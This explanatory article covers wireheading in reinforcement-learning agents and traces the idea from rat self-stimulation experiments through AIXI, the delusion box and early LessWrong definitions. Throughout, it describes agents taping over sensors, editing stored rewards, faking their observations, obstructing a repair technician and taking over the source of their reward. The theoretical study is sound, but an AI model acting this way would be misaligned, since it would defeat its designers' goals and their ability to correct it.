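# Passive and Active Wireheading in AI Agents, and the Dispute over Which Defines the Term

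## What wireheading is, and the two ways it can come about

Wireheading is a failure that can occur in any agent, living or artificial, that is guided by a reward. The reward should track something worth having, such as food or a clean floor. An agent is wireheaded when its reward is high for reasons unrelated to that thing. Writers on artificial intelligence took the word from science fiction, which had taken the idea from experiments on rats in the 1950s. They have used it for two situations. In passive wireheading, something goes wrong with the reward and the agent merely receives the result. In active wireheading, the agent itself interferes with the reward. Writers disagree about which of the two should be called wireheading.

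### How a reward reaches an agent

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. At each time step, the agent receives an observation that reveals part of the world's state, and it picks an action. The action changes the state, and the agent then receives a new observation and a number called the reward signal.

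Suppose a cleaning robot has a dust sensor on its underside. The state includes where the robot and the dust are. The observation is whatever the robot's camera and sensors pick up, and the actions are moves such as driving forward or switching on the brush. The reward signal is 1 at every step when the dust sensor reads "clean" and 0 otherwise.

The robot's objective covers all its future rewards, with the nearer ones counting for more. Formally, it maximises the expected value of a discounted sum:

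r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ is the one after it, and the discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.99, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100.

That formula doesn't include dust. The designer intends the robot to maximize a true reward, the reward each state would earn if it were measured correctly, but the robot receives only a signal that has passed through several physical parts. Light bounces off the floor into the sensor, which puts out a voltage. A program turns the voltage into a 1 or a 0, and a memory cell holds the digit until the learning algorithm reads it. In other systems, a person is also involved, pressing a button or scoring an answer. Together, these links form the reward channel. They all exist in the same world as the robot, so dirt can block them, an intruder can tamper with them, and the robot's own brush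 can knock them loose.

An example with invented numbers shows why a designer might worry. Suppose honest cleaning keeps the sensor at "clean" on 80 percent of steps, for a discounted total of 80 when γ is 0.99. If the robot instead spends five steps, with no reward, taping over the sensor so that it always reads "clean", the total is 0.99⁵ × 100, or about 95. With γ at 0.9, cleaning is worth 8 and taping about 5.9, so a robot that discounts future reward more heavily does better to keep cleaning. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, write that reinforcement-learning agents have an incentive to "shortcut the reward sensor", and call this the wireheading problem. Such an incentive follows from the objective alone, and doesn't establish whether a particular trained agent would ever discover it or act on it.

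### Rats with electrodes, people with wires

James Olds and Peter Milner discovered the original effect by accident at McGill University in Montreal. Olds was using a hand-held button to send quarter-second bursts of current into the brain of a rat that was loose in an open test area. He noticed that the rat kept going back to the place where it had received the last burst, according to the National Academy of Sciences' biographical memoir *James Olds* (1999). In later experiments, rats could press a lever to deliver the current themselves.

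*Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area* (Olds and Milner, 1954) made the lever experiment famous. SimpleStudy's revision guide for school students, *Olds & Milner (1954) Positive Reinforcement Produced by Electrical Stimulation*, describes the design. Fifteen male rats had electrodes in various parts of the brain. On each of two to four days, they spent three hours in a box where pressing the lever delivered current, then half an hour with the current off. The four rats with electrodes in the septal area, a region of the forebrain, spent 75 to 92 percent of the time responding while the current was on, and 6 to 21 percent once it was off.

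Olds (1958), in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, later described much stronger effects. His rats found the pedal by chance, because it lay where they would step while looking out of the box's only opening. With the electrode in one of the most effective sites, a rat began searching the box after one shock, manipulating whatever lay in its path until it hit the pedal again. After two or three presses, it pressed once or twice a second. The highest rates reached 7,000 presses an hour. Well-fed rats would also cross an electrified grid to reach the next lever, enduring more pain than rats that had gone 24 hours without food would endure for a meal.

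The rats in the 1954 experiment could hardly have pressed until they starved to death, as the popular story has it, because the sessions were short, the rats ate normally outside the box, and the researchers killed them all afterwards to examine their brains. Olds came closer to that story in 1958, when he ran sessions of 24 and 48 hours in which rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus, a structure at the base of the brain, pressed until they were exhausted. But the rat whose record he printed pressed for 26 hours, slept, and then started again. Rats with electrodes in the forebrain seemed to become satisfied after a while. One rat with a septal electrode, the placement named in the 1954 paper's title, pressed 1,000 times when it had one hour a day and the same number when it had the whole day. Rats did starve in some later experiments, in which the experimenters offered a choice of food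 or stimulation for a limited time each day and the rats spent that time on the stimulation.

For the later use of the word, the place where the current enters matters more than the death toll. Olds found sites where hunger made a rat press faster, and others where the current made it eat more. He took such results to suggest that the electrode excites the cells through which food and sex normally have their rewarding effect. If so, the wire joins the reward channel partway along, past the point where the meal would have come in. (A rat has no designer, so "true reward" applies to it only loosely, as whatever the pleasure of eating evolved to track.)

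The rat case contains both forms of wireheading, which may be one reason it has been used to support so many different arguments. The experimenters implanted the wire in the rat's brain and connected it to the lever, but only the rat switched on the current in the lever box. In the open test area, Olds switched it on with a button, and the rat went where he had rewarded it for going.

The name comes from Larry Niven. In his novella *Death by Ecstasy* (1969) and other stories set in the same future, a wirehead is a person with an implant that feeds current to the brain's pleasure centre. In these stories, it is the most addictive habit known, and most wireheads die because they neglect everything else. Niven explains the habit by referring to the rats, including their starvation. The stories also include an involuntary version, in which one person uses a device called a tasp to stimulate another's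 pleasure centre from a distance. Niven's characters regard using it without consent as a violation.

### Two experience machines

Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) describes a machine similar to Niven's implant. It could give a person any experience they desired, from writing a great novel to making a friend, while they floated in a tank with electrodes on the brain. Nozick expected nearly everyone to refuse to plug in for life, and took the refusal as evidence against hedonism, the view that only pleasure and pain make a life go well or badly for the person living it. To rule out some other reasons for refusing, he stipulated that users forget having entered and that everyone else can plug in too, so nobody need stay outside to look after others.

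Most people say they would refuse to enter the experience machine. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* cites one survey in which 84 percent turned down the 1974 version and another, with a shorter text, in which 71 percent did. Everitt and Hutter apply the thought experiment to artificial agents in a note. They write that a reinforcement-learning agent would enter the machine, but a utility agent, which ranks outcomes by its model of the world's state rather than by the reward signal, would not. A utility agent can foresee that entering would leave the outside world unchanged.

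Nozick's experience machine replaces everything a person perceives, whereas Niven's wire leaves perception alone and changes only how things feel. People seem to care about the difference. When Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven replaced the machine with a pill that brings the pleasure but does not distort the user's view of the world, the share willing to take the offer rose from 29 to 53 percent. An artificial agent can likewise either falsify its observations or keep an accurate picture of its surroundings and alter only its reward. The "delusion box", a thought experiment about idealised agents that rewrite their own input, is an example of the first kind, like Nozick's machine.

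Nozick's subject chooses to enter the experience machine, but the philosopher Felipe De Brigard, following an idea Adam Kolber put forward in 1994, asked about a person who is already inside. In his scenario, as The Chronicle of Higher Education retells it, a man tells you that there has been a mistake, that your brain has been in an experience machine, and that your whole life so far has been a computer program. He then asks whether you would like to come out. *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?* (De Brigard, 2010) uses people's answers to argue that their reaction to Nozick's thought experiment shows no special attachment to reality.

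De Brigard asked undergraduates with no background in philosophy whether they would leave the machine, and varied what he told them about their lives outside it. Of those told nothing, 54 percent chose to leave. Of those told they were prisoners in a maximum-security jail in West Virginia, 13 percent chose to leave. Of those told they were multimillionaire artists living in Monaco, half chose to leave. Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, puts each group at 24 students, so the numbers who chose to leave were about thirteen, three and twelve, and the "no details" and "Monaco" groups differed by a single student. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the 13 percent without mentioning the prison, which makes the reversal look far more dramatic than it was.

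De Brigard's explanation is status quo bias, an irrational preference for leaving things as they are. Weijers (2013), in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, traces this bias to people giving a prospective gain only about half the weight of an equal loss. The familiar life put at risk by Nozick's offer is the real one, but in the inverted case it is the simulated one, and people prefer to keep that instead.

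The inference can be challenged on several grounds. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, points out that the inverted case shifts the bias toward the machine, which is now the status quo. Many more people also stayed when the alternative was prison than when it was Monaco, as one would expect if people value reality but value pleasure more. In Rowland's own survey, which made the two lives equally happy and asked which a stranger should choose, 73 of 81 people picked the real one. Leaving the machine also means losing everyone you know, which is a reason to stay whether or not you care about reality. In Weijers's test of the uninverted case, the share of people who would enter the machine rose from 42 to 68 percent when the scenario added that the subject's family and friends had all gone into machines of their own.

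The surveys barely change the argument about hedonism, but the inverted case is still useful for understanding wireheading. De Brigard's subject did nothing to get into the machine and so isn't responsible for being there, but once the subject learns about the machine, staying is a choice.

### Passive and active wireheading

In passive wireheading, the reward signal is high and disconnected from the task because of something the agent did not cause. In active wireheading, the agent's own actions disconnect the signal from the task and raise it. These labels are not standard. Most authors either write "wireheading" without saying which form they mean or draw the contrast in their own words, and many recent papers call the active form "reward tampering".

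Both forms are narrower than reward hacking, which means getting a high reward in any way the designer did not intend. A robot that sweeps dust under the rug is hacking its reward but not wireheading, because its sensor still correctly registers that the floor beneath it is clean.

The contrast between passive and active wireheading can conflate three questions: who or what caused the corruption, whether the agent aimed at it, and what the agent does once the signal is high. The agent may do the same thing at that point however the signal became high. The two definitions above address only the first question. Five mishaps of the cleaning robot show how the same answer to one question can go with different answers to the others.

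| Case | What happens | Cause of the false reading | Did the robot aim at it? | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuck sensor | The sensor jams at "clean" | A failed part | No | Every action earns the same, so the signal no longer favours cleaning |
| Outsider's feed | An intruder transmits "clean" whenever the robot heads where the intruder wants it | The intruder | No | The robot learns the intruder's route |
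| Blind spot | The robot blunders into a corner where the sensor fails, and stays | A fault in that spot, plus the robot's own path | Not on arrival; perhaps in staying | It sits in the corner |
| Covered sensor | The robot tapes over the sensor | The robot | Yes | Its reward no longer depends on the floor |
| Edited reward | The robot writes a 1 into the memory cell that holds its reward | The robot | Yes | The same, even while the sensor reads "dirty" |

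Everyone would call the stuck sensor and the outsider's feed passive, but they cause the owner very different problems. A stuck sensor gives the robot no direction, while an intruder's signal steers it clearly towards someone else's ends, as Olds steered the rat in the open test area when he held the button. The covered sensor and the edited reward are plainly active. They differ in which link the robot attacks, much as Nozick's machine differs from Niven's wire. Tape over the sensor gives the robot a false observation of the floor, while an edit to memory can leave its knowledge of the dirt intact.

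Even without an intruder, an agent can cause wireheading unintentionally. Suppose the robot drives over a sock, which wraps round the sensor. The robot's action broke the channel and raised the signal, so by the definition this is active wireheading, though the robot did not aim for that result. An author who thinks of wireheading as a kind of cheating will want to exclude this case, but one who is concerned with whether the floor gets cleaned has no reason to.

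The blind spot is the hardest case to classify. The fault was there before the robot arrived, and the robot did not go looking for it, but the robot's own behaviour keeps the signal high from then on. The robot may not be staying there on purpose. A simple learning rule that strengthens whatever behaviour came before a high reward would keep the robot in that corner even if it had no internal model of its sensor. A planning agent that had such a model, and had worked out that the sensor fails there, would stay in the same place. Telling the two apart would require changing the situation, for instance by giving the robot evidence of a second faulty corner it had never visited, because only the planner would have a reason to drive straight there.

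The cause also has little effect on what happens afterwards. The robot with the jammed sensor and the robot with the taped one both receive a reward of 1 at every step. If a technician comes to repair the sensor, both would lose the same amount of reward, so a robot that plans ahead has the same incentive to obstruct the technician whether or not it caused the problem.

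## 2008 to 2011: idealised agents that choose to fake their own input

A robot has a reason to obstruct the technician only if it can foresee what it would lose from the repair. Between 2008 and 2011, several researchers studied idealised agents with this kind of foresight. The agents modelled the world well and, in the mathematical work, had unlimited computing power. The researchers asked what such an agent would do if it could interfere with its own reward. Because this was a question about the agent's choice, the agent in their examples nearly always did the interfering itself, and active wireheading became the standard case in theory.

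### Omohundro's chess robot

In a discussion of self-modification in *The basic AI drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) argued that almost all advanced AI systems would protect their utility functions from modification and their "utility measurement systems from corruption". A utility function assigns each outcome a number for how desirable it is. A corrupted measurement would produce what Omohundro called counterfeit utility, a high number without the outcome it stands for.

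Omohundro explained the reasoning in March 2008 at a conference in Memphis, and later posted the transcript as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). A system that can rewrite its own software will want to become faster and better at learning. But a rewrite that changed its goals would be disastrous by its current goals, because the new version would spend its whole future pursuing something else. Omohundro gives the example of an agent that loves books, which has every reason to prevent an arsonist from giving it the goal of burning them.

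Omohundro also discussed wireheading by name in the talk, and compared it to the rats' behaviour. He said that whether an AI system would do it depends on how its designers formulate the utility function. A chess robot might have an internal register that counts the games it has won. If its utility function is "make this register as big as possible", a subprogram can increment the register without playing any chess. If the function refers to games won in the world, incrementing the register does not increase its utility. Omohundro thus treats wireheading as something that results from a design mistake and that a well-designed agent would guard against.

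The argument for guarding the utility function doesn't cover the function's inputs, though. The badly designed chess robot could refuse every change to its function and still fill the register with false wins. The remedy is also easier to state in English than to build. A heating system has access to a thermometer's reading, and its designer must somehow make it try to control the room's temperature instead of the reading. The designer of a chess robot that learns of its wins through a register has the same problem.

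### AIXI and the comparison with drugs

AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal reward-maximising agent with unlimited computing power, allowed researchers to state the problem more precisely. It acts in cycles numbered from 1 to m, the end of its life. In each cycle k it takes an action aₖ and receives an observation oₖ and a reward rₖ. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gives the decision rule in one line:

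aₖ = arg max_aₖ Σ_oₖrₖ … max_aₘ Σ_oₘrₘ (rₖ + … + rₘ) · Σ_q 2^(−ℓ(q))

The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each q is a computer program that takes the agent's actions and outputs observations and rewards, which makes it a possible description of the world outside the agent. The last sum includes only programs that reproduce everything AIXI has received so far, along with the possible future under consideration. A program of length ℓ(q) bits has weight 2^(−ℓ(q)), so a 10-bit program counts eight times as much as a 13-bit one. AIXI therefore favours simple explanations without ruling out complicated ones.

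The bracket adds up all the rewards from now until the end of the agent's life. The alternating "max" and "Σ" signs represent planning. At each future step, AIXI assumes it will take the best available action and averages over what the world might send back. It then takes the first action of the best plan. No real computer could follow the rule exactly, because that would require considering every possible program.

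The rule contains the reward signal but has no term for the true reward. Suppose a teacher presses a button whenever AIXI does something useful. One program might predict reward from the teacher's approval, and another from a current in the button's wire. Both match past rewards as long as nobody has touched the wire. If AIXI becomes confident that it could supply the current itself, the rule gives it no reason to keep pleasing the teacher. *Embedded Agency* (2019) uses the same example, in which the programmers hope that AIXI will work out what they value, but taking control of the button is an even better way to maximise reward. Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued earlier that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel, according to LessWrong's *Delusion Box*.

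Hutter himself initially expected AIXI to resist hacking its own reward, because hacking was unlikely to help it survive in the long run. He compared this to most people's avoidance of hard drugs. But in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) also warned that a sufficiently intelligent agent might manipulate or threaten the people who reward it. If there were no people to manipulate and the reward served the agent's survival, AIXI might "directly hack into its reward feedback".

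The comparison works only if the hack shortens the agent's life. Suppose a robot has 1,000 steps to live and honest work yields a reward of 0.8 per step, for a total of 800. A hack that yields 1 per step but lets the battery run out after 100 steps gives a total of 100, so the robot should refuse it. But the robot could also set its reward to 1 and keep charging its battery, for a total close to 1,000. An agent that plans over its whole life would look for that combination. Hutter's argument therefore gives AIXI a reason to hack without shortening its life, and a reason to abstain only if it can't.

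Hutter's position shifted. In the 2012 article, he imagined a humanoid robot with AIXI for a brain and asked whether it would "take drugs", meaning hack its reward. He answered "likely no" and cited a 2011 paper that had reached the opposite conclusion. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, which he co-wrote in 2020, cites the same paper for AIXI's "eventual degeneration into reward hijacking".

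### A box between the agent and the world

The paper Hutter pointed to, Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), includes the means of faking an observation in its model. In the usual model, the agent receives the environment's output directly. Ring and Orseau divide the environment into an inner environment, which is the world proper, and a delusion box, which can change the inner environment's output before the agent receives it.

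At each step t, the agent chooses a pair of actions, ⟨dₜ, aᵉₜ⟩. The second, aᵉₜ, is an ordinary action in the inner environment, such as driving forward. The first, dₜ, is a program for the delusion box. The inner environment produces an observation oᵉₜ, the box runs the program on it, and the agent receives the result:

oₜ = dₜ(oᵉₜ)

The box starts with the identity function, which passes everything through unchanged. Only the agent can program it, and the inner environment has no access to the program.

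If the cleaning robot had such a box, it would at first receive exactly what the room sends, "dirty, reward 0". With the floor still dirty, it could program the box to change only the reward and receive "dirty, reward 1", or to change both parts and receive "clean, reward 1".

Ring and Orseau then ask which agents would use the box. They compare four, all built on the same planning rule as AIXI:

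v(ha) = Σ_o ρ(o | ha) · v(hao)

v(h) = w(t, |h|) · u(h) + max_a v(ha)

Here h is the history of actions and observations so far, and ρ represents the agent's beliefs about which environment it is in. The first line gives the value of taking action a, averaged over the observations that might follow. The second line gives the value of a history, which is its utility u multiplied by a weight w for how much that moment matters to the agent, plus the value of the best next action. The agents differ only in u and w.

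| Agent | Utility u | Moments that count | Uses the box? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The latest reward, from 0 to 1 | All steps up to a fixed horizon, equally | Yes |
| Goal-seeking | 1 when its observations meet the goal, which can happen once; otherwise 0 | All steps, with the weight halving at each one | Yes |
| Prediction-seeking | 1 if it predicted its latest observation correctly; otherwise 0 | All steps up to a fixed horizon, equally | Yes |
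| Knowledge-seeking | −ρ(h), which is higher the less probable the history was in advance | One moment, a fixed distance ahead | Not consistently |

The answers in the last column are weaker than theorems. Ring and Orseau present most of their results as "statements" supported by "arguments", and give proofs where they can.

### Why three of the agents use the box

The reinforcement-learning agent has the simplest reason. It can program the box to output a reward of 1 at every step, the most it could ever receive. The only complication is that it may not be sure the box exists. Let p be the probability it assigns to the box, and r̄ its average reward per step without using it. Using the box is worth more than p per step. Abstaining is worth less than p · r̄ + (1 − p), which generously assumes that an abstaining agent in a world without a box would earn the maximum. So the agent will use the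 box at the latest when

p > 1/(2 − r̄).

If the cleaning robot honestly earns 0.8 per step, the threshold is 1/1.2, or about 83 percent. If it earns only 0.2, the threshold falls to about 56 percent. An agent that earns more honestly has less to gain from the box, so it needs to be surer of the box before using it. Once it is certain, though, it will use the box whenever its average honest reward is below 1.

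This agent only has to falsify the reward, so it can leave the rest of its observation unchanged. Its situation resembles Niven's wire more than Nozick's experience machine. Ring and Orseau compare it to drug use, but note that their agent, unlike a human user, can still reason and receive information from the world. That difference weakens Hutter's reason for expecting AIXI to resist.

The goal-seeking agent must falsify more, since it recognises success by its observations. It programs the box to display the shortest series of observations that would satisfy the goal. Each step of delay halves the value of success, so if the fake series takes 3 steps and really achieving the goal takes 10, the agent should try the box when it puts the chance that the box exists above 2^(3−10), or 1 in 128.

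This result does not refute Omohundro's view that a goal about the world would prevent wireheading, because none of the four agents has such a goal. The goal-seeking agent is satisfied when the floor looks clean, since its goal is about its observations, whereas a utility agent would want the floor to be clean. Bill Hibbard's reply to Ring and Orseau starts from this difference.

The prediction-seeking agent uses the box to show itself the same picture all the time, because that picture is perfectly predictable and a real room is full of things it might predict wrongly. Ring and Orseau argue that the agent would discover the box before it had learned to predict the room. Each wrong prediction eliminates at least half of the remaining hypotheses, weighted by their probability, so learning a hypothesis that starts with probability 1/2ⁿ takes roughly n errors at most. To use invented numbers,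 if the exact truth about the room starts at 1/2¹⁰⁰, and all the worlds with a delusion box together start at 1/2¹⁰, the agent might need 100 errors to understand the room but only 10 to become convinced that the box exists, after which it would shut out the room permanently.

Ring and Orseau do not use the word "wireheading" for this. They write that an intelligent agent will likely find "a shortcut, or rather, a short-circuit", and give the example of an agent reprogramming the hardware that delivers its reward. They add that, from the agent's perspective, it is just doing its job.

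### The agent that wants to be surprised

The knowledge-seeking agent's goal is to rule out as many hypotheses about its environment as it can. It does this by finding observations to which it assigned low probability, so its utility is −ρ(h). The delusion box is a poor source of these because the agent wrote the box's program and can already predict how it will transform any input. Faked observations can at most confirm that the box is there. The agent has to let real observations through to find out which of the many possible environments it is in.

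Orseau put the point informally in an interview with Muehlhauser (2013), *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*. He said that rewards are easy to fake, but that an agent cannot introduce new knowledge into its environment because it already knows whatever it would introduce. He thought knowledge-seeking might be the only non-trivial utility function with this property.

The 2011 paper claims only that an optimal version of the agent, which already has full knowledge of the true environment when it plans, will not use the box *consistently*. Ring and Orseau expect the learning version to behave similarly. In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, Orseau (2011) proved that a knowledge-seeking agent explores its world optimally in the long run for certain choices of w. However, he told Muehlhauser that the proof covers only deterministic environments. The agent may mistake random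 noise for information and "stare at a detuned TV screen forever". Orseau accepted that this could also be called self-delusion. At the time, he was finishing a paper with Tor Lattimore and Hutter on a version of the agent that would not have this defect.

A more practical problem is that the knowledge-seeking agent has no incentive to do tasks such as cleaning floors. It has no reward to fake because its designer has given up the reward channel, which is the usual means of giving an agent tasks. Its example therefore offers little help to someone who wants a task done. Orseau nevertheless presents the agent's independence from any teacher as an advantage, and Ring and Orseau conclude that such an agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence.

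### The simpleton gambit

An agent that uses the delusion box keeps its intelligence. In a companion paper, *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents*, Orseau and Ring (2011) asked whether an agent would give up its intelligence as well. Here the environment can read the agent's code but not change it, so only the agent can modify it. They call the test the Simpleton Gambit. As LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit* describes it, the agent can get the largest available reward only by rewriting itself into a program that can do nothing but repeat some default action.

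A reward maximiser should accept the gambit, because its objective is a sum of rewards that gives no separate value to remaining intelligent. If honest work would yield a total reward of 80 over the agent's life and becoming a simpleton would yield 100, it should become a simpleton. The main danger is that the agent has misjudged the offer, in which case it would receive very little and could no longer do anything about it. If a false offer yields nothing, this agent should accept only when it is more than 80 percent sure that the offer is genuine.

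The same reasoning applies to agents with other goals, provided the environment offers what they value. A goal-seeking agent should accept if becoming a simpleton leads to the desired observations sooner. More surprisingly, the knowledge-seeking agent, which turned down the box, would also seem to have reason to accept if the environment offered to show the simpleton more than an intelligent agent could discover by exploring. Its utility depends on how improbable its history is at one future moment, and it would still have a history as a simpleton. Whether the prediction-seeking agent should accept largely depends on whether a simpleton can still make predictions that count.

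So an agent can be immune to faking its input and still have a reason to destroy its own mind. In the delusion box, the reward maximiser receives a reward that the inner environment never sent. In the gambit, the environment really does send the reward, in exchange for the agent destroying its mind. If the designer wanted clean floors, this looks more like the intruder sending the robot "clean" signals for going where the intruder wants than like the robot taping over its sensor, except that here the agent understands the bargain and agrees to it.

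### Taking over the source of the reward

In *Learning What to Value* (2011), Daniel Dewey similarly argued that reward maximisers in general try to bring about futures in which they receive as much reward as possible, whatever the people giving the reward intended. While such an agent is weak, it may get the most reward by doing what those people want. Once it is powerful enough to take over the source of its reward, it can get more by doing that instead.

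*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) illustrates the change with a bear. A trainer can reward a cub with fish for good behaviour, but the training may fail when the cub becomes a grizzly that understands its own strength and can take the fish from the trainer's hand.

Dewey's alternative was to have the agent judge possible futures by a utility function instead of by the reward it would receive in them. *Embedded Agency* illustrates the difference with a box that issues rewards according to what is happening in the world. An agent whose goal is a high output from the box has a reason to hack it. Its designers could instead have the agent use the box as it is now to score the predicted outcome of every plan. For the cleaning robot, taping over the sensor would produce many future readings of "clean", so a reward maximiser would rate that plan highly. An agent that evaluates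 the predicted state of the floor would give the plan a low score because the floor would still be dirty.

The change protects the evaluator from hacking, provided that the evaluator scores the floor itself. If it scores predicted camera images, the robot can get a high score with a picture of a clean floor. The goal-seeking agent has the same problem, and Omohundro's distinction between the register and the games won does not solve it.

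### Why accidents hardly arise in these models

All these arguments depend on the agent knowing a great deal. Ring and Orseau's agents do not know at the outset that part of each action programs a delusion box. Ring and Orseau assume that an agent has explored enough to assign the box whatever probability the argument requires. A real agent might never try the relevant action, particularly if people watch it closely during training. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* suggests that such an agent might still work out later that its past rewards came through a particular mechanism, and that tampering with the mechanism would increase its reward. But this requires the agent to reason about something it has never done.

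The agents also plan with unlimited computation and can use the box without penalty. In the first half of Ring and Orseau's paper they cannot die either, so they have "nothing to lose". In the second half they can die, and the reward maximiser comes to behave like an agent whose only aim is survival. These assumptions are suited to working out which actions maximise reward in principle, but they are of little use for predicting how a simple learner with no model of its sensor would behave.

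They also leave almost no room for passive wireheading. The delusion box begins by passing everything through unchanged, and only the agent can program it, so the agent never finds its input already falsified. One could add an accident to the model by jamming the box so that it always outputs a reward of 1, but the reinforcement-learning agent would then have nothing to decide, as with the stuck sensor. Ring and Orseau break ties lexicographically, so the agent would take the first action in the list at every step, and the floor would go uncleaned because of an arbitrary tie-breaking rule.

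If an intruder supplied false rewards, AIXI would have a decision to make, but it would have no way to identify those rewards as false. Its hypotheses are about which rewards will arrive, and the intruder is one more cause of them. To call the result wireheading, an observer has to compare the signal with a true reward that is not part of AIXI's rule.

Orseau and Ring came closer to a passive case in a paper presented in 2012. They pointed out that a real agent's memory is part of its environment, so the environment can alter it. Orseau told Muehlhauser that an agent would generally have difficulty noticing such changes, and that future AI systems would probably face an enormous number of attempts to hack them. In this model, the agent can be interfered with even if it did nothing to cause it. But the altered memory need not contain a higher reward, so passive wireheading is only one of many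 things that could go wrong.

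## 2011 to 2014: the first attempts at a definition

On 27 November 2012, Anja Heinisch posted "A definition of wireheading" on LessWrong, a discussion site. Heinisch was a visiting fellow at the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that studied the risks of advanced AI, and had found no consistent definition of the term. People on LessWrong used it for drug addiction, for Nozick's experience machine and for computers that rewrite their own goals. Heinisch suspected that part of the disagreement was only about the word.

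Earlier that month, Heinisch, in *Universal agents and utility functions*, had considered what happens when something overwrites the part of an agent's memory that holds its utility function. The post lists three possible causes: an accident, programmers correcting a mistake, or "an attempt to wirehead". At this stage, then, the term was narrower than in the later definition. It covered something an agent tries to do, but not an accident with the same result.

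### Wireheaded, or wireheading itself

Heinisch reasons that because computing power is scarce, an agent can't calculate exactly how good the world is by its own standards. Instead, it evaluates its model of the world with a substitute measure that takes less computation. In animals, for example, stimulation of the pleasure centre is a substitute measure of genetic fitness.

Under this definition, an agent is *wireheaded* if it "systematically exploits some discrepancy" between its true utility, calculated from reality, and its substitute utility, calculated from its model of reality. It *wireheads itself* if it "(deliberately) creates or searches for such discrepancies".

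In notation that is not Heinisch's, let U be the true utility function, w the actual state of the world, V the substitute function, and m the agent's model. The discrepancy, V(m) − U(w), can arise because V differs from U or because m differs from w. Heinisch makes a similar point about computer memory. A program fetches its utility function from one address and its record of the past from another, so there are at least two places to tamper with.

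The word "exploits" describes something an agent does, although "wireheaded" sounds like something that happens to it. On a strict reading, a robot whose sensor has jammed at "clean" isn't wireheaded, because it receives a high reward whatever it does and so isn't exploiting anything. The robot that blunders into a blind spot and stays there is wireheaded. It doesn't need to understand what it is doing, since Heinisch counts even a bacterium that swims towards sugar as an agent to a tiny degree.

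If that robot looks for a second blind spot, it wireheads itself, even though it has still broken nothing. Heinisch therefore distinguishes taking advantage of a gap from making or seeking one. This differs slightly from the distinction between passive and active wireheading, which depends on who caused the gap. The purest passive case meets neither of Heinisch's definitions.

### The rat, the pill and the growing number

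The rat in the lever box is wireheaded, since it keeps pressing for a reward that brings no food. It is harder to say whether the rat wireheads itself. The experimenters created the gap when they implanted the electrode, but Olds's rats searched the box for the pedal after a single shock. That search might count as wireheading themselves if "deliberately" is optional, as the brackets suggest. If it is required, the rat would have to be looking for a false reward as such, and pressing a lever doesn't show that. A rat strapped down while a timer switched on the current could get just as much stimulation without being wireheaded.

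Heinisch's example of a drug is soma, the harmless pill that characters in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* take whenever they feel bad. Someone on soma may know that the pill is causing their good mood. In that case, the model m is accurate and the fault is in V, which now registers happiness however life is going. The person creates the gap by taking the pill on purpose, so this is a case of wireheading oneself.

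In the machine example, an artificial general intelligence first rewrites its utility function to always return the maximum. It then goes to great lengths to enlarge the set of floating-point numbers its computer can represent, so that the maximum can be higher. The standard 64-bit version of floating point, the usual format for storing very large and very small numbers, stops at about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸. Each extra exponent bit roughly squares that limit, so there is no natural point at which to stop. Heinisch imagines an extreme version, the "Utilitron", that turns the whole universe into storage for gigantic numbers.

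The machine creates the gap by rewriting its function and exploits it by expanding its memory, so it meets both definitions. But it isn't obvious that a utility-maximising agent would do either. An agent that judged the rewrite by its present function would normally reject it, for the reasons Omohundro gave. And once the function returned the same value for everything, the agent would have no reason to build more memory. It would have reason to take both steps only if it wanted the number itself to be large.

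*Universal agents and utility functions* had already examined how much depends on which function does the judging. Heinisch compared three agents that know their utility function may change:

- One judges the whole future by its present function.
- One adds up the utility it will register at each step, by whatever function it has at that step.
- One counts only the verdict of the function it will have at the end.

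The simpleton gambit offers an agent maximal utility in exchange for its intelligence. The agent that counts only the utility at the end always accepts. The agent that adds up utility step by step accepts if the later gain outweighs the loss from the change, as measured by its present utility function. Heinisch still leaned towards the step-by-step design, because the agent that relies on its present utility function would plan for opportunities that its future self would not take.

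### Tyler's case for a second word

Heinisch's definition covers errors in both V and m, so an agent that falsifies its score and one that falsifies its picture of the world are both wireheads. Tim Tyler, who had written several essays on the subject, wanted to separate the two cases. In the comments on Heinisch's post, he proposed "utility counterfeiting" as the umbrella term, with "wirehead problem" for getting utility directly and "pornography problem" for getting it by manipulating sensory input, as with the experience machine or the delusion box. Under these terms, a cleaning robot that edits its stored reward has the wirehead problem, and one that tapes over its sensor has the pornography problem.

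Heinisch liked the term "utility counterfeiting" but replied that people on LessWrong already counted the experience machine as wireheading, and suggested "self-delusion" for the sensory kind. Tyler objected that a delusion is a belief held in spite of the evidence, and that pornography doesn't require such a belief. This objection could also apply to Ring and Orseau's reinforcement-learning agent, which chose the program in its box and doesn't need to believe what the box shows it.

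Not all of Tyler's own examples fit the scheme. *The Wirehead Problem* describes a superintelligence that has to cool the planet by minimising thermometer readings and dips the thermometers in liquid nitrogen. Another, much like Omohundro's chess robot, has to find prime numbers but just increases its counter. Tyler treats both as wireheading, although chilling a thermometer falsifies an input. In the comments, Tyler also said that the word should be reserved for the simpleton gambit, which doesn't require anyone to tamper with the score.

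The distinction between editing the stored reward and taping over the sensor is still useful, because the two kinds of tampering call for different protections. But it doesn't separate passive from active wireheading, since an outsider could do either as easily as the robot could. Tyler's essay defines wireheads as agents who "have short-circuited their reward systems", which means the agent causes the short circuit, but then gives as an example rodents whose electrodes somebody else had connected.

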